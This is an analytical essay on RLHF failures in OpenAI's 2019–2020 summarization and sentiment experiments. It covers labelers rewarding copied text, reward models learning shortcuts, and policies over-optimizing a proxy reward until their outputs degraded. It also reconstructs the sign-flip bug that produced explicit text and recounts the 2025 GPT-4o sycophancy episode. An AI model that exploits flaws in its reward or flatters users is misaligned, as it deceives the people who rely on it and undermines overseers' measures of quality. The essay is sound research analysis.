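The break-even point is one labeler in six, below which training would reduce copying. Above that point, copying rises quickly, because dividing the reward by a β of 0.1 takes the tenth power of the odds that labelers prefer the copy.

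Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derived this rule in general form in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p of raters prefers one of two outputs, the best policy weights that output by p^(1/β) times its probability under the reference model. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. If β is 0.1 and the reference model writes both outputs equally often, an output that 80% of raters prefer appears 99.9999% of the time.

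With β = 1, the rate in the copying example would rise only from 8.3% to about 11%. It would stay below the labelers' 58% because the policy still depends on the reference model's low rate. According to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), a model trained at β = 1 produces an output less often than raters prefer it whenever the reference model writes it less than half the time.

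In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia applied the same reasoning to models that agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. They argue that optimization amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create it, and they tested part of this. For each prompt in a set containing false beliefs, public reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others.

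Their equations assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. OpenAI's policies fell well short of it in the mock sentiment task, so the 70% does not predict what its training would have produced. On news articles, OpenAI's model copied 98% of its sentences. In this simple model, copies would have to win about 65% of comparisons to produce that result. On TL;DR, β was only 0.03, so a 53% win rate would be enough to explain the 71% copying that OpenAI measured, and a 58% win rate would have pushed copying above 99%. Either the TL;DR labelers preferred copies only slightly, or training stopped far from the optimum.

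The example also leaves out OpenAI's rescaling of the reward scores to a standard deviation of 1, and the paper does not give their standard deviation before rescaling. If it had been 2, the gap of 0.32 would have shrunk to 0.16, and copying would have reached only about 31%. If it had been 0.5, the gap would have doubled and copying would have reached 98%. If the reward model's scores had depended only on copying, the gap after rescaling would have been about 3.6, even if the labelers had chosen copies in just 51% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, the best policy would then copy practically every time.

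## Were the labelers wrong, and did better labeling end the copying?

The main evidence that the labelers were wrong is that they preferred copied text to human-written summaries. If those summaries were poor, the labelers may have judged well.

### Many of the news references were poor

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, 2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate the bullet-point references for 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles and summaries of the same articles by a range of models. Three workers marked each summary as faithful to the article or not, and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

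Annotators rated the references faithful 84% of the time, compared with 97% for Pegasus, a model trained to imitate those same references. Pegasus also beat the references on coherence (3.93 to 3.20) and relevance (4.38 to 3.94), as did most of the other models. According to *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), researchers had largely ignored the problem because the references had been useful for training.

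People can write much better summaries than these. Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers at $4 an article to summarize 50 CNN/Daily Mail stories and 50 from XSum, a collection of BBC stories with one-sentence summaries. Mechanical Turk workers rated the freelancers' summaries faithful 93% of the time and gave them 4.39 for coherence. The original reference summaries in the two collections averaged 64% for faithfulness and 3.59 for coherence.

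The freelancers reworded heavily, although nobody had asked them to. Their copied passages averaged two words, and Zhang and colleagues found no wholly copied sentence in the ten summaries they examined by hand. OpenAI's 2019 labelers never had summaries like these to choose from.

But they might not have taken it, since a person can prefer copied text without being careless. Zhang and colleagues had six annotators compare the freelancers' summaries with those from a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, whose copied passages averaged 12 words. The annotators split evenly overall, but their individual tastes were stable and differed widely. One annotator, who had also written summaries for the study, reworded when writing but preferred the model's more heavily copied summaries 57% of the time.

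Poor references probably don't explain everything, because crowd workers can be lenient about them. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected ratings of CNN/Daily Mail summaries from experts and crowd workers. One reference, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends with a prompt to click for more Manchester United news. Experts gave it 2.3 out of 5 for relevance, and crowd workers 4.4. Another mentions an "incident" without making clear what happened. Experts gave it 2.0 for coherence, and crowd workers 4.0. Fabbri and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate flaws, so they don't show how often the two groups disagree.

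People also don't prefer copied openings in every test. In *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019), labelers compared summaries of 100 articles from XSum and an older collection, DUC2003. They scored the human-written references highest for readability and relevance, and found the copied openings readable but less relevant. But they did not score accuracy, and when Zhang and colleagues asked workers about it, the workers called only 37% of the XSum references faithful.

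### Rewording often cost accuracy

In OpenAI's 2019 check, the models that reworded the source text also made far more false statements. Other summarizers of the period had the same problem. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) took sentences from several of these summarizers, removed any that were exact copies or unbroken pieces of a source sentence, and asked annotators whether the source supported the rest.

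On CNN/Daily Mail, where the models reworded lightly, annotators called their sentences faithful 64% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On XSum, where nearly every three-word sequence in the output was new, the range was 39% to 61%. The annotators also agreed less with one another on XSum, which suggests that errors are harder to spot in heavily reworded text.

Fabbri and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked whole systems using Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. The share of two-word sequences in a system's summaries that were not found in the source had a correlation of −0.54 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, but only −0.10 with their ratings of relevance. Systems that copied more tended to be more accurate but hardly more relevant, so copying would have told a labeler something about a summary's accuracy but very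 little about whether it covered the main points.

Better models can reword without losing as much accuracy. Among the CNN/Daily Mail systems that Durmus and colleagues tested, one built on the pretrained model BERT used new three-word sequences 39% of the time and scored 95% for faithfulness. An older system with a built-in copying mechanism used them 13% of the time and scored 70%.

Some apparent progress in accuracy came from extra copying. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) found that methods for improving faithfulness didn't consistently beat a control that copied equally often. They then trained a selector to pick the most faithful and reworded summary for each document. In human evaluations on two datasets, the selected summaries were more faithful than the baseline system's and copied less.

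According to *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), this line of work left out the effort readers need to verify a reworded claim. That effort matters a great deal for the 2019 labelers, because the researchers thought the labelers saved time by checking for copied sentences.

### How OpenAI changed the labeling

Many of the same researchers tried again on Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They used models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, built like GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. They wrote that the 2019 summaries had been good according to the labelers but "fairly low-quality according to the researchers".

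The team now collected labels in large batches and retrained between batches. Labelers compared two summaries at a time instead of four, and the summaries came from earlier models and the references as well as the current policy. The team trained four successive reward models, the first on about 11,000 comparisons and the last on about 65,000.

OpenAI recruited labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these OpenAI immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. It paid by the hour, so rushing no longer earned more, though slow workers could still fail the speed threshold.

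The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. Each labeler got 10–20% of their questions from a common pool, and OpenAI showed them cases where they had disagreed with others. In most batches, labelers also compared the supervised model's summaries with the references, to check whether their standards were drifting. The result stayed roughly constant.

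Labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post and compared the two summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that this exposed ambiguities a labeler might miss after reading the post. It also made labelers read the summaries before they could look for copied sentences.

The labelers' instructions had changed too. In 2019 the only fault they listed for Reddit summaries was invented information. The new instructions listed six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Essence, or how well a summary represented the post, now mattered most, ahead of accuracy. The published excerpt of the new instructions has no rule against copying.

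### Did the labelers now agree with the researchers?

Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2), and researchers agreed with one another on 73% (±4). These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2019 ones, because random guessing gives 50% agreement with two options but gave 25% in 2019.

Agreement rates can be roughly corrected for chance by putting them on a scale where guessing is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%. For Reddit summaries in 2019, the authors' agreement was 48% with one another but only 17% with the labelers. (The second figure would be 28% if the paper's main text is right and its table wrong.) In 2020, researchers' agreement was 46% with one another and 54% with the labelers. The task was about as subjective as before, but the labelers' judgments were now much closer to the researchers'.

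These figures somewhat overstate how often the 2020 labelers agreed with the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person had no preference, and they used summaries from only one model, the one for which they had the most labels of their own. They estimated agreement at 73% (±3) across the whole training set. Labelers also had to agree with the researchers to keep the job, so a high rate shows that the selection and training worked, but is weaker evidence that other readers would share the researchers' taste.

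### The trained labelers still preferred lead-3 on news

These labelers are the closest we have to careful judges of the 2019 result. Stiennon and colleagues asked them to score news summaries from 1 to 7, and told them to put less weight on flow so that the bullet-point references wouldn't be marked down. Lead-3 still scored higher than the references.

| News summary | Average length in characters | Overall score (1–7) |
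|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, a Google model trained on the references | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit preferences | 175 | 5.25 |

Much of lead-3's advantage came from its length, since a longer summary can cover more. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that lead-3 would have scored 5.68 at the references' average length, which reduces its advantage over them from 0.69 points to 0.14.

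The researchers then read a sample of 143 judgments to check for labeler mistakes. In 20 of them, the labeler had rated lead-3 above the reference summary by three points or more, and the explanations made sense. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point of the article, often because the highlights were written for readers who had seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article. They concluded that the labelers had been reasonable and that using the highlights as reference summaries was potentially a problem.

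One article describes a Dutch technology firm that hired a pair of pole-dancing robots to draw people to an event in London. The reference summary says the robots are made from old car parts, have security cameras for heads and come from an artist's show, but it doesn't mention the firm or the event. It scored 3, while lead-3, which mentions both, scored 7.

This seems to account for only part of the 2019 preference for lead-3. Labelers favoured lead-3 by three points or more in 20 of the 143 judgments, and favoured the reference by that much in 7. If the score differences follow a bell curve, these counts imply that a trained labeler would prefer lead-3 to the reference about 61% of the time, and a majority of three labelers about 67% of the time. In 2019 the majority preferred lead-3 on 89% of news articles.

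This estimate is crude, and the two tests differed in ways that affect it in opposite directions. In 2019 OpenAI limited lead-3 to 75 tokens, very roughly 340 characters, which gave lead-3 much less of a length advantage. But it also cut the articles short, which counted against the references. I would conclude only that the 2019 labelers had good reasons to prefer lead-3 on news, but preferred it by more than careful judges probably would have.

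The opening of an article also isn't a very informative summary. In *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people answered questions about news stories after reading only a summary. They got 36% right from the opening sentences, 29% from a model's reworded summaries, and 66% from a system that chose which sentences to copy. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Yet participants ranked the reworded summaries above the openings, perhaps because the openings averaged 106 words and the reworded summaries 62.

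### On Reddit, the trained labelers rejected the copies

Reddit posts seldom put the main point first, and here the trained labelers' verdict was very different from the one in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did poorly. They print scores for three posts:

| Post | Writer's own summary | First two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| An employee forgot to give her boss a schedule | 6 | 3 |
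| A teenager can't tell whether he is in a relationship | 6 | 1 |
| A boyfriend neglects his studies for a video game | 7 | 2 |

The copied sentences got full marks for accuracy every time. But in the third post, they contain only a greeting and a statement that the couple have been dating for a year "and it has been great", and the labeler gave that summary 1 out of 7 for coverage.

In 2019, by contrast, labelers preferred lead-3 to the Reddit writers' own summaries on 97% of posts. Some of the change must come from the references. OpenAI had since removed summaries shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48, along with some profane ones, so the seven-word summary of the Emma Blackery post would no longer qualify. Lead-3 also has one more sentence than the baseline in the table. But neither difference explains why labelers would score a copied opening at 1 or 2 out of 7. The 2019 labelers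 seem to have used a standard on Reddit that the researchers would have rejected.

### Better summaries of Reddit posts

Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on their choices over the filtered references 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained the same way as the smaller one, it was about 70%, or 65% after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries. That model's summaries received a perfect overall score on 45% of posts, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the supervised model of the same size.

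These win rates are much lower than the copying model's 96% against Reddit references in 2019. They are also more believable, because the labelers now largely shared the researchers' standard and the references were better.

### How much did the new models copy?

Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the percentage of a summary's two-word sequences that also appear, in the same order, in its source. A summary made only of copied sentences would score close to 100%.

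| Model | Reddit, 1.3B | Reddit, 6.7B | News, 1.3B | News, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 66.7% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Supervised on Reddit summaries | 49.0% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| Supervised, then preference-trained | 53.3% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 51.2% |

*Overlap between summary and source, by number of parameters. The news references score 36.8%.*

Preference training reduced copying in the larger model and slightly increased it in the smaller one. Neither model came close to copying everything. The paper doesn't count whole copied sentences, so it has no figure directly comparable to the 71% and 98% from 2019.

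The researchers also checked whether people favoured the summary with more copying when both came from the same model. For the smaller supervised model, the researchers chose it 62% of the time (±4) and the labelers 58% (±1). The labelers chose it 56% of the time for the larger supervised model, 53% for the larger preference-trained model, and 50% for a model trained on the news references.

This supports the idea that it is sensible to favour copying when a model rewords badly. The researchers shared the labelers' preference for copying on the weakest model's summaries, and the labelers' preference faded as the models improved. The 2019 model was smaller still, so a careful labeler would have had even more reason to favour copies from it. Its size could also have been a reason to choose a stronger starting model before blaming the labels.

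### Which change made the difference?

Between 2019 and 2020 OpenAI changed the labelers, their pay, their instructions and the timing of their work. It also changed the models' size and starting point, the data, the length limit and parts of the training algorithm. Stiennon and colleagues tested a few of these changes separately, but did not measure their effects on copying. The policy reached a higher reward when it didn't share parameters with the network that estimates its future reward. Doubling the number of comparisons improved the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size improved it by about 1.8.

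The supervised starting point is the best-supported explanation for the drop in copying. Under the same labeling system, the 2019 model that began with supervised training copied 6% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries, while the one that didn't copied 71%. All the 2020 preference-trained models also began with supervised training, so they would probably have copied little on Reddit even with the old labels. Their low copying is therefore weak evidence that better labeling reduced copying.

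The labeling changes brought labelers into closer agreement with the researchers, since the policy's starting point could not have taught labelers a new standard. Nobody can say which change mattered most, because nobody compared hourly pay with payment by the task, or labelers who wrote down their first interpretation with labelers who didn't. Labeling in batches gave OpenAI time to train and correct people, but it never ran the same training with live labeling.

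Removing weak labels after collecting them seems to have made little difference. When Stiennon and colleagues dropped comparisons from the workers who agreed with them least, the reward model didn't improve. Dropping low-confidence answers made it slightly worse.

The researchers also never tested better labeling on news, where copying had been most extreme. They trained on Reddit posts instead, largely because copying was so hard to beat on CNN/Daily Mail, and had their models summarize news only to test transfer. If OpenAI had trained on the careful labelers' ratings of news, the best-rated summaries would have been the first three sentences of the article. A model could well have learned to copy again, this time with the researchers' approval. That outcome isn't certain, because when two summaries came from the same news-trained model, labelers chose the longer one 62% of the time and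 didn't care about copying.

### The new reward models had shortcuts of their own

Careful labels didn't stop the reward models from learning crude rules, such as favoring longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then asked other people to compare the versions. When an edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

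The smaller reward model also learned from the data to favor summaries that ask for advice. About two-thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, and many asked for advice. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The smaller model preferred the version with the irrelevant question 66% of the time, compared with only about 25% for the larger one.

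Training hard against such a model makes its errors much more visible. The team trained a series of policies on an earlier reward model, with a progressively weaker KL penalty. As the penalty weakened, labelers at first liked the summaries more. Then quality fell while the predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The final models had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 nats from their supervised starting points. Samples from a policy at 250 nats repeat the same misspelled phrases whatever the post is about, and many end with a profane demand for change and "pls halp", though they still convey the rough gist of the post.

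### When users are the labelers

By 2025 companies could collect judgments from the people using their products, who are not trained or paid to give them. On April 25 that year, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering and more willing to endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

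OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so the case only suggests that they contributed to the flattery.

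In a more controlled experiment, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found a similar bias on a minority of prompts in public reward models unrelated to ChatGPT's ratings.

OpenAI's usual checks had not caught GPT-4o's flattery. The automated evaluations looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the model because of the positive results.

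## What exactly did the sign error reverse?

While the copying started with the labelers' choices, the second failure started in OpenAI's code, during a run on the sentiment task. Training reversed the labelers' judgments, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they had judged badly this time.

A refactor, meant to reorganise the code without changing its behaviour, introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this "would usually produce incoherent text". In this case, however, the mistake reversed the KL penalty as well. The model therefore pursued negative sentiment while the penalty still held it to natural language. It ended up writing only sexually explicit continuations, which labelers had been told to treat as strongly negative. Ziegler and colleagues found the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

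OpenAI describes the bug in almost the same words in its summary of the paper. OpenAI never published the faulty code, so any account of what the bug did, including the one below, is reconstructed from a few sentences.

### Which reward changed sign?

In those sentences, "the reward" could mean either the reward model's score r or the modified reward R, which the policy trains on. R is r minus the KL penalty, β log(π/ρ).

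If "the reward" means r, flipping it alone gives −r − β log(π/ρ). The penalty still works as intended, so the text should stay fluent, but OpenAI said that flipping the reward usually produces incoherent text. Flipping the penalty as well gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the policy for moving away from natural language. That should produce gibberish, but OpenAI reported fluent text.

Now suppose it means R. Flipping the whole of R gives −r + β log(π/ρ), and incoherent text is what we would expect. If the bug had also turned the minus sign in front of the penalty into a plus, inside R, the second flip would have undone the first for the penalty only:

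$$-\left(r + \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}\right) = -r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

This reading fits everything in the paragraph. Reversing only the reward would normally produce nonsense, but the error also reversed the penalty, and the output was fluent but bad.

The terms used in the code support the same reading. In Hugging Face's walkthrough of the code that OpenAI released, the reward model's output is the "score", and the "rewards" are what the policy trains on after the KL term is included. A researcher who worked with that code every day and wrote that a bug had flipped the reward would probably have meant the total. But the wording may have been loose, and five words about what "usually" happens are weak evidence.

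The error's final effect is much more certain than how it came about. Of the four possible sign combinations for r and the penalty, only −r − β log(π/ρ) rewards text that is both fluent and bad. Two misplaced sign flips had the same effect as reversing only the reward model's score.

A single mistake could also have done it. Many programs minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, and the loss here would be β log(π/ρ) − r. If the minus sign were deleted, the loss would become β log(π/ρ) + r, and minimising that is the same as maximising −r − β log(π/ρ). This would be one sign change in the code, though someone counting flips from R would count two. We can't tell from the outcome which kind of code OpenAI had.

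### Four versions of the objective

A toy example shows why the two signs have such different effects. Suppose the policy can write only four texts and β is 0.5. The numbers are invented, though the scores are roughly on OpenAI's normalised scale.

| Text | Probability under the reference model (ρ) | Score (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0 |
| Happy | 0.28 | +2 |
| Explicit | 0.02 | −4 |
| Gibberish | 0.000000001 | 0 |

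The score of 0 for gibberish is arbitrary, because the reward model's scores on strange text are unreliable.

When the penalty has the right sign, the best policy multiplies each text's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), where r is the text's reward score, or by exp(−r/β) if the reward is reversed. With β at 0.5, these factors are exp(2r) and exp(−2r).

| Text | Correct objective: ρ × exp(2r) | Reversed reward: ρ × exp(−2r) |
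|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 | 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 |
| Happy | 0.28 × 54.6 = 15.29 | 0.28 × 0.018 = 0.005 |
| Explicit | 0.02 × 0.00034 = 0.000007 | 0.02 × 2,981 = 59.62 |
| Gibberish | 0.000000001 | 0.000000001 |
| Total | 15.99 | 60.32 |

Dividing each entry by its column's total gives the probabilities. Under the correct objective, the policy writes happy text 15.29/15.99 = 96% of the time and neutral text the other 4%. With the reward reversed, it writes explicit text 59.62/60.32 = 99% of the time. Gibberish stays very rare in both cases because its score is too low to offset its tiny starting probability.

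The reversed run is more extreme than the correct one, even though explicit text starts out fourteen times rarer than happy text. The explicit text's score is further from zero, so the exponential gives it a much larger factor (2,981 against 55). Even if the reference model wrote explicit text only once in about 4,000 continuations, the reversed run would make it roughly as common as neutral text.

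The formula no longer applies when the penalty has the wrong sign, because the policy then earns a bonus for diverging from the reference model. KL divergence is convex, so a mixture of two policies never diverges more than the two do on average. The mixture's average score is the average of their scores. No mixture can therefore earn more than the better of the two policies, so the best policy puts all its probability on one text. A policy that always writes the text y earns r(y), or −r(y) if the reward is reversed, plus a bonus of β log(1/ρ(y)).

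| Text | Bonus: 0.5 × log(1/ρ) | Penalty reversed | Reward and penalty both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.18 | 0 + 0.18 = 0.18 | 0 + 0.18 = 0.18 |
| Happy | 0.64 | 2 + 0.64 = 2.64 | −2 + 0.64 = −1.36 |
| Explicit | 1.96 | −4 + 1.96 = −2.04 | 4 + 1.96 = 5.96 |
| Gibberish | 10.36 | 0 + 10.36 = 10.36 | 0 + 10.36 = 10.36 |

Gibberish has by far the highest score in both columns, and the direction of the reward makes little difference. Its one-in-a-billion probability kept it out of the first two runs but now gives it the largest bonus.

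The table gives the best possible policy, which a real run might not find. In the toy example, a policy that starts from the reference model would almost never sample the gibberish. At a one-in-a-billion chance per sample, two million samples would have a 0.2% chance of including it even once, and PPO can only reinforce text it has sampled. The policy would more likely get stuck on happy or explicit text, because any text that becomes more common also starts to receive a bonus.

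GPT-2 has no such gap. It writes one token at a time, and any token can become a little more likely without the whole passage turning to nonsense at once. Ziegler and colleagues also showed that PPO does reach incoherent text. Their policy trained with no penalty for divergence ended up repeating "easily easily easily", and a bonus for divergence would push harder in that direction. They presumably had this kind of result in mind when they wrote that flipping the reward usually gives incoherent text.

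"Maximally bad" needs some qualification. Training pushed the policy toward text that the reward model scored as low as possible without a large KL divergence from the original language model. A string of random characters might well have annoyed a labeler more than an explicit scene, but it would have incurred a far larger KL penalty.

### Why the KL readings would have looked normal

A sharp rise in the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model during training means the policy is moving away from natural language, and it is the usual sign that something has gone wrong. The double flip would probably not have caused such a rise. This is an inference from the method, because OpenAI published no measurements from the run.

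For the published sentiment models, OpenAI adjusted β until the divergence reached 10 nats. If the faulty run adjusted β the same way, its divergence would also have settled near 10 nats, because its penalty worked as intended. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction.

In the toy example, the correct policy has a divergence of 1.05 nats with β at 0.5. Reversing the reward at the same β raises the divergence to 3.8 nats, so the difference would be visible if β were fixed. But a controller that adjusts β to reach 1.05 nats would raise it to about 1.2 in the reversed run. The policy would then write explicit text 42% of the time, with the same divergence as the correct policy. The only sign of the error would be the higher β, which is hard to interpret because OpenAI's runs with different random seeds already needed different values of β to reach the same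 target.

Ten nats also leaves plenty of room for a policy to specialise. If the reference model writes a certain kind of text with probability p, and the policy writes only that kind, keeping the texts within it in their original proportions, the policy's divergence is log(1/p). Writing only a kind of text that turns up once in a thousand continuations gives a divergence of 6.9 nats, and 10 nats corresponds to a kind that turns up once in 22,000. Gibberish gives a much larger divergence. If the policy always wrote one fixed string of 24 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the reference model, the divergence would be about 166 nats.

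A reversed penalty would have been easy to see, and the controller would have made it worse, since it can change the penalty's size but not its sign. If the penalty were reversed, a divergence above the target would raise β, increasing the bonus for diverging and pushing the divergence higher.

The controller also limits where the second flip could have been. One way to reverse the penalty is to calculate log(ρ/π) instead of log(π/ρ). If the controller had received the same quantity, the divergence would have been negative, always below the target, and the controller would have cut β by 2% at every step. Hugging Face's listing of the controller implies one step per batch of 1,024 continuations, or nearly 2,000 steps in a full run. After 350 steps, β would have fallen to less than a thousandth of its starting value. The penalty would have almost disappeared, and the text would very probably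 have ended up like that of the run without a penalty. Since the faulty model still wrote fluently when training finished, either the controller received the correct value and the flip came later, where the code combines the penalty with the score, or the run used a fixed β.

The reward model's score was the measurement most likely to reveal the error, but only if it was recorded before its sign was flipped. That raw score would have fallen steadily as the policy moved towards text that labelers disliked, while the flipped score would have risen steadily and looked like success. Ziegler and colleagues don't report which of the two they plotted.

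### The same slip in print

Sign errors are easy to make in this kind of work because researchers think in terms of quantities to maximise, such as rewards and probabilities, while standard optimisation software minimises. Someone has to add a minus sign at each conversion, and the formula looks just as plausible without it.

The 2019 paper has an example of a sign error in its first equation, which gives the reward model's loss without the minus sign. Training on the printed loss would give the labelers' favourites the lowest scores, and it would never finish, because lowering the chosen continuation's score always lowers the loss further.

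If OpenAI's code had contained this mistake, the results would have looked much like those of the real bug. A policy trained on that reward model with a correct R, including its penalty, would have written fluent text that labelers disliked. The learning curve would still have risen, because it would have plotted the reversed score.

The results rule this out for the published models. If the models had been trained with the loss as printed, labelers would not have preferred the trained sentiment model to the zero-shot one, and the learned reward in the mock task would not have raised the classifier's score. The match between Hugging Face's learning curves and those of OpenAI's released code doesn't help rule it out, because the curves would also match if the reward model were reversed in both.

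Hugging Face made the other slip, in the penalty, when it described its reconstruction in 2023. Its worked example multiplies the differences in log probability by β and then adds them to the score, where the paper subtracts them. For the response ", he would", with β at 0.15, the three per-token rewards come out like this:

| Token | Difference in log probability | Reward as Hugging Face printed it | Reward under the paper's formula |
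|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.33 | −0.050 | +0.050 |
| Second | −0.04 | −0.006 | +0.006 |
| Third, with the score of 0.4 | +0.64 | 0.495 | 0.305 |
| Total | +0.26 | 0.439 | 0.361 |

The difference of 0.08 is harmless for one response. Over a whole run, though, it amounts to the reversed penalty in the toy example, because the printed version rewards the policy for making the third token more likely than the reference model does.

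It is almost certainly a slip in the description, not in the program Hugging Face ran. The same passage calls the term a penalty to discourage the policy from straying. Hugging Face also reported a divergence of 17.5 nats in one run of a larger model as a sign of trouble, and a program that rewarded divergence would have produced a much larger one. The curves are evidence here too, because a reversed penalty would have visibly changed the training.

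Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for the company's library for training language models with reinforcement learning, correctly defines the total reward as the score minus `non_score_reward`, which is β times the divergence. The 2023 walkthrough uses the same name for the same quantity but adds it. The name encourages the mistake, since anybody would expect to add a reward. It would suit a variable that already included the minus sign, and a program could reasonably store the penalty either way. The sign can flip when a refactor changes the convention in one file while another file still assumes the old one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the 2019 bug arose this way, but it is an ordinary way to reverse a KL penalty by mistake.

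A reward can also fail without a sign error. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes a user's attempt to train GPT-2 on music with OpenAI's released code in late 2019 and early 2020. The code gave a fixed reward of −1 to samples that didn't end cleanly, which it checked by looking for a period. The user's tunes, written in a text notation called ABC, mostly had no periods, so every sample got −1 and training was impossible. The user had not noticed the rule during earlier work on poetry, and found the cause only after rereading OpenAI's paper, which mentions it briefly.

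This fault produced no striking output. When every text has the same score, the best policy is the reference model, and reversing the sign would change nothing.

The same rule may have rewarded continuations without a properly placed period in OpenAI's faulty sentiment run. The fragment of the released code that the music project reproduces applies the −1 inside the function that returns the score. If the faulty version did the same and the sign was flipped afterwards, such a continuation would have earned +1, as much as one that the reward model scored one standard deviation below average. With β at 0.5, that would multiply its odds by about 7, far less than the factor of 2,981 for explicit text in the toy example.

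## Why did the model turn to explicit text, and why did nobody stop it?

When the reward for cheerful prose was reversed, the model wrote sexually explicit text rather than gloomy text because OpenAI had instructed its labelers to rate explicit text lower than sad text.

### What labelers had to reject

The instructions for the sentiment task told labelers to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation, considering the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood that the events implied. If a continuation contained sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content, labelers had to "treat it as strongly negative" and not choose it, "even if it expresses a positive attitude".

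No such rule covered sad text. Labelers always had to pick one of the four continuations, so when all four were sad, they picked the least sad one. An explicit continuation could be picked only if all four were offensive or the labeler made a mistake. Text that is picked occasionally ends up with a moderately low score, while training lowers the score of text that is never picked every time it appears. The reward model's loss sets no lower limit on that score, but OpenAI made only one pass through the labels, which in practice limited how far it could fall.

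As an invented example, suppose that labelers pick a sad continuation over a neutral one 20% of the time, and mistakenly pick an explicit one over a neutral one only 2% of the time. The learned scores for sad and explicit text would then be 1.39 and 3.89 below the neutral score. With the reward reversed, the KL penalty working normally and β at 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of sad text against neutral text by 16, and the odds of explicit text against neutral text by 2,401. The last column assumes that, without the rule, labelers would have found explicit scenes as happy as neutral ones.

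| Text | Share under the reference model | Share after reversed training, with the rule | Share after reversed training, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 89% | 3% | 36% |
| Sad | 10% | 6% | 64% |
| Explicit | 1% | 91% | 0.4% |

*Illustrative figures, which ignore the rescaling of the reward model's scores.*

Without the rule against explicit text, the reversed run would have produced mostly sad prose. The rule made sense, because a model trained to write happy scenes could otherwise have drifted towards happy sex scenes. But a rule that excludes one kind of text also trains the reward model to recognize that text and give it low scores, and reversing the sign of the reward makes the lowest-scoring text the target.

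The rule also covered "otherwise offensive" text, but Ziegler and colleagues report only sexual content and don't explain why. The KL penalty is one likely reason, since it is smallest for the low-scoring text that the reference model is already most likely to write. That model had trained on books, and sex scenes are probably more common in fiction than slurs. In one sample in the paper, a line of dialogue breaks off as a character criticises someone's clothes, and a model with no preference training continues with "old-fashioned, sexy little dress". Chance may also have played a part, since the first kind of offensive text to appear often could have crowded out the others.

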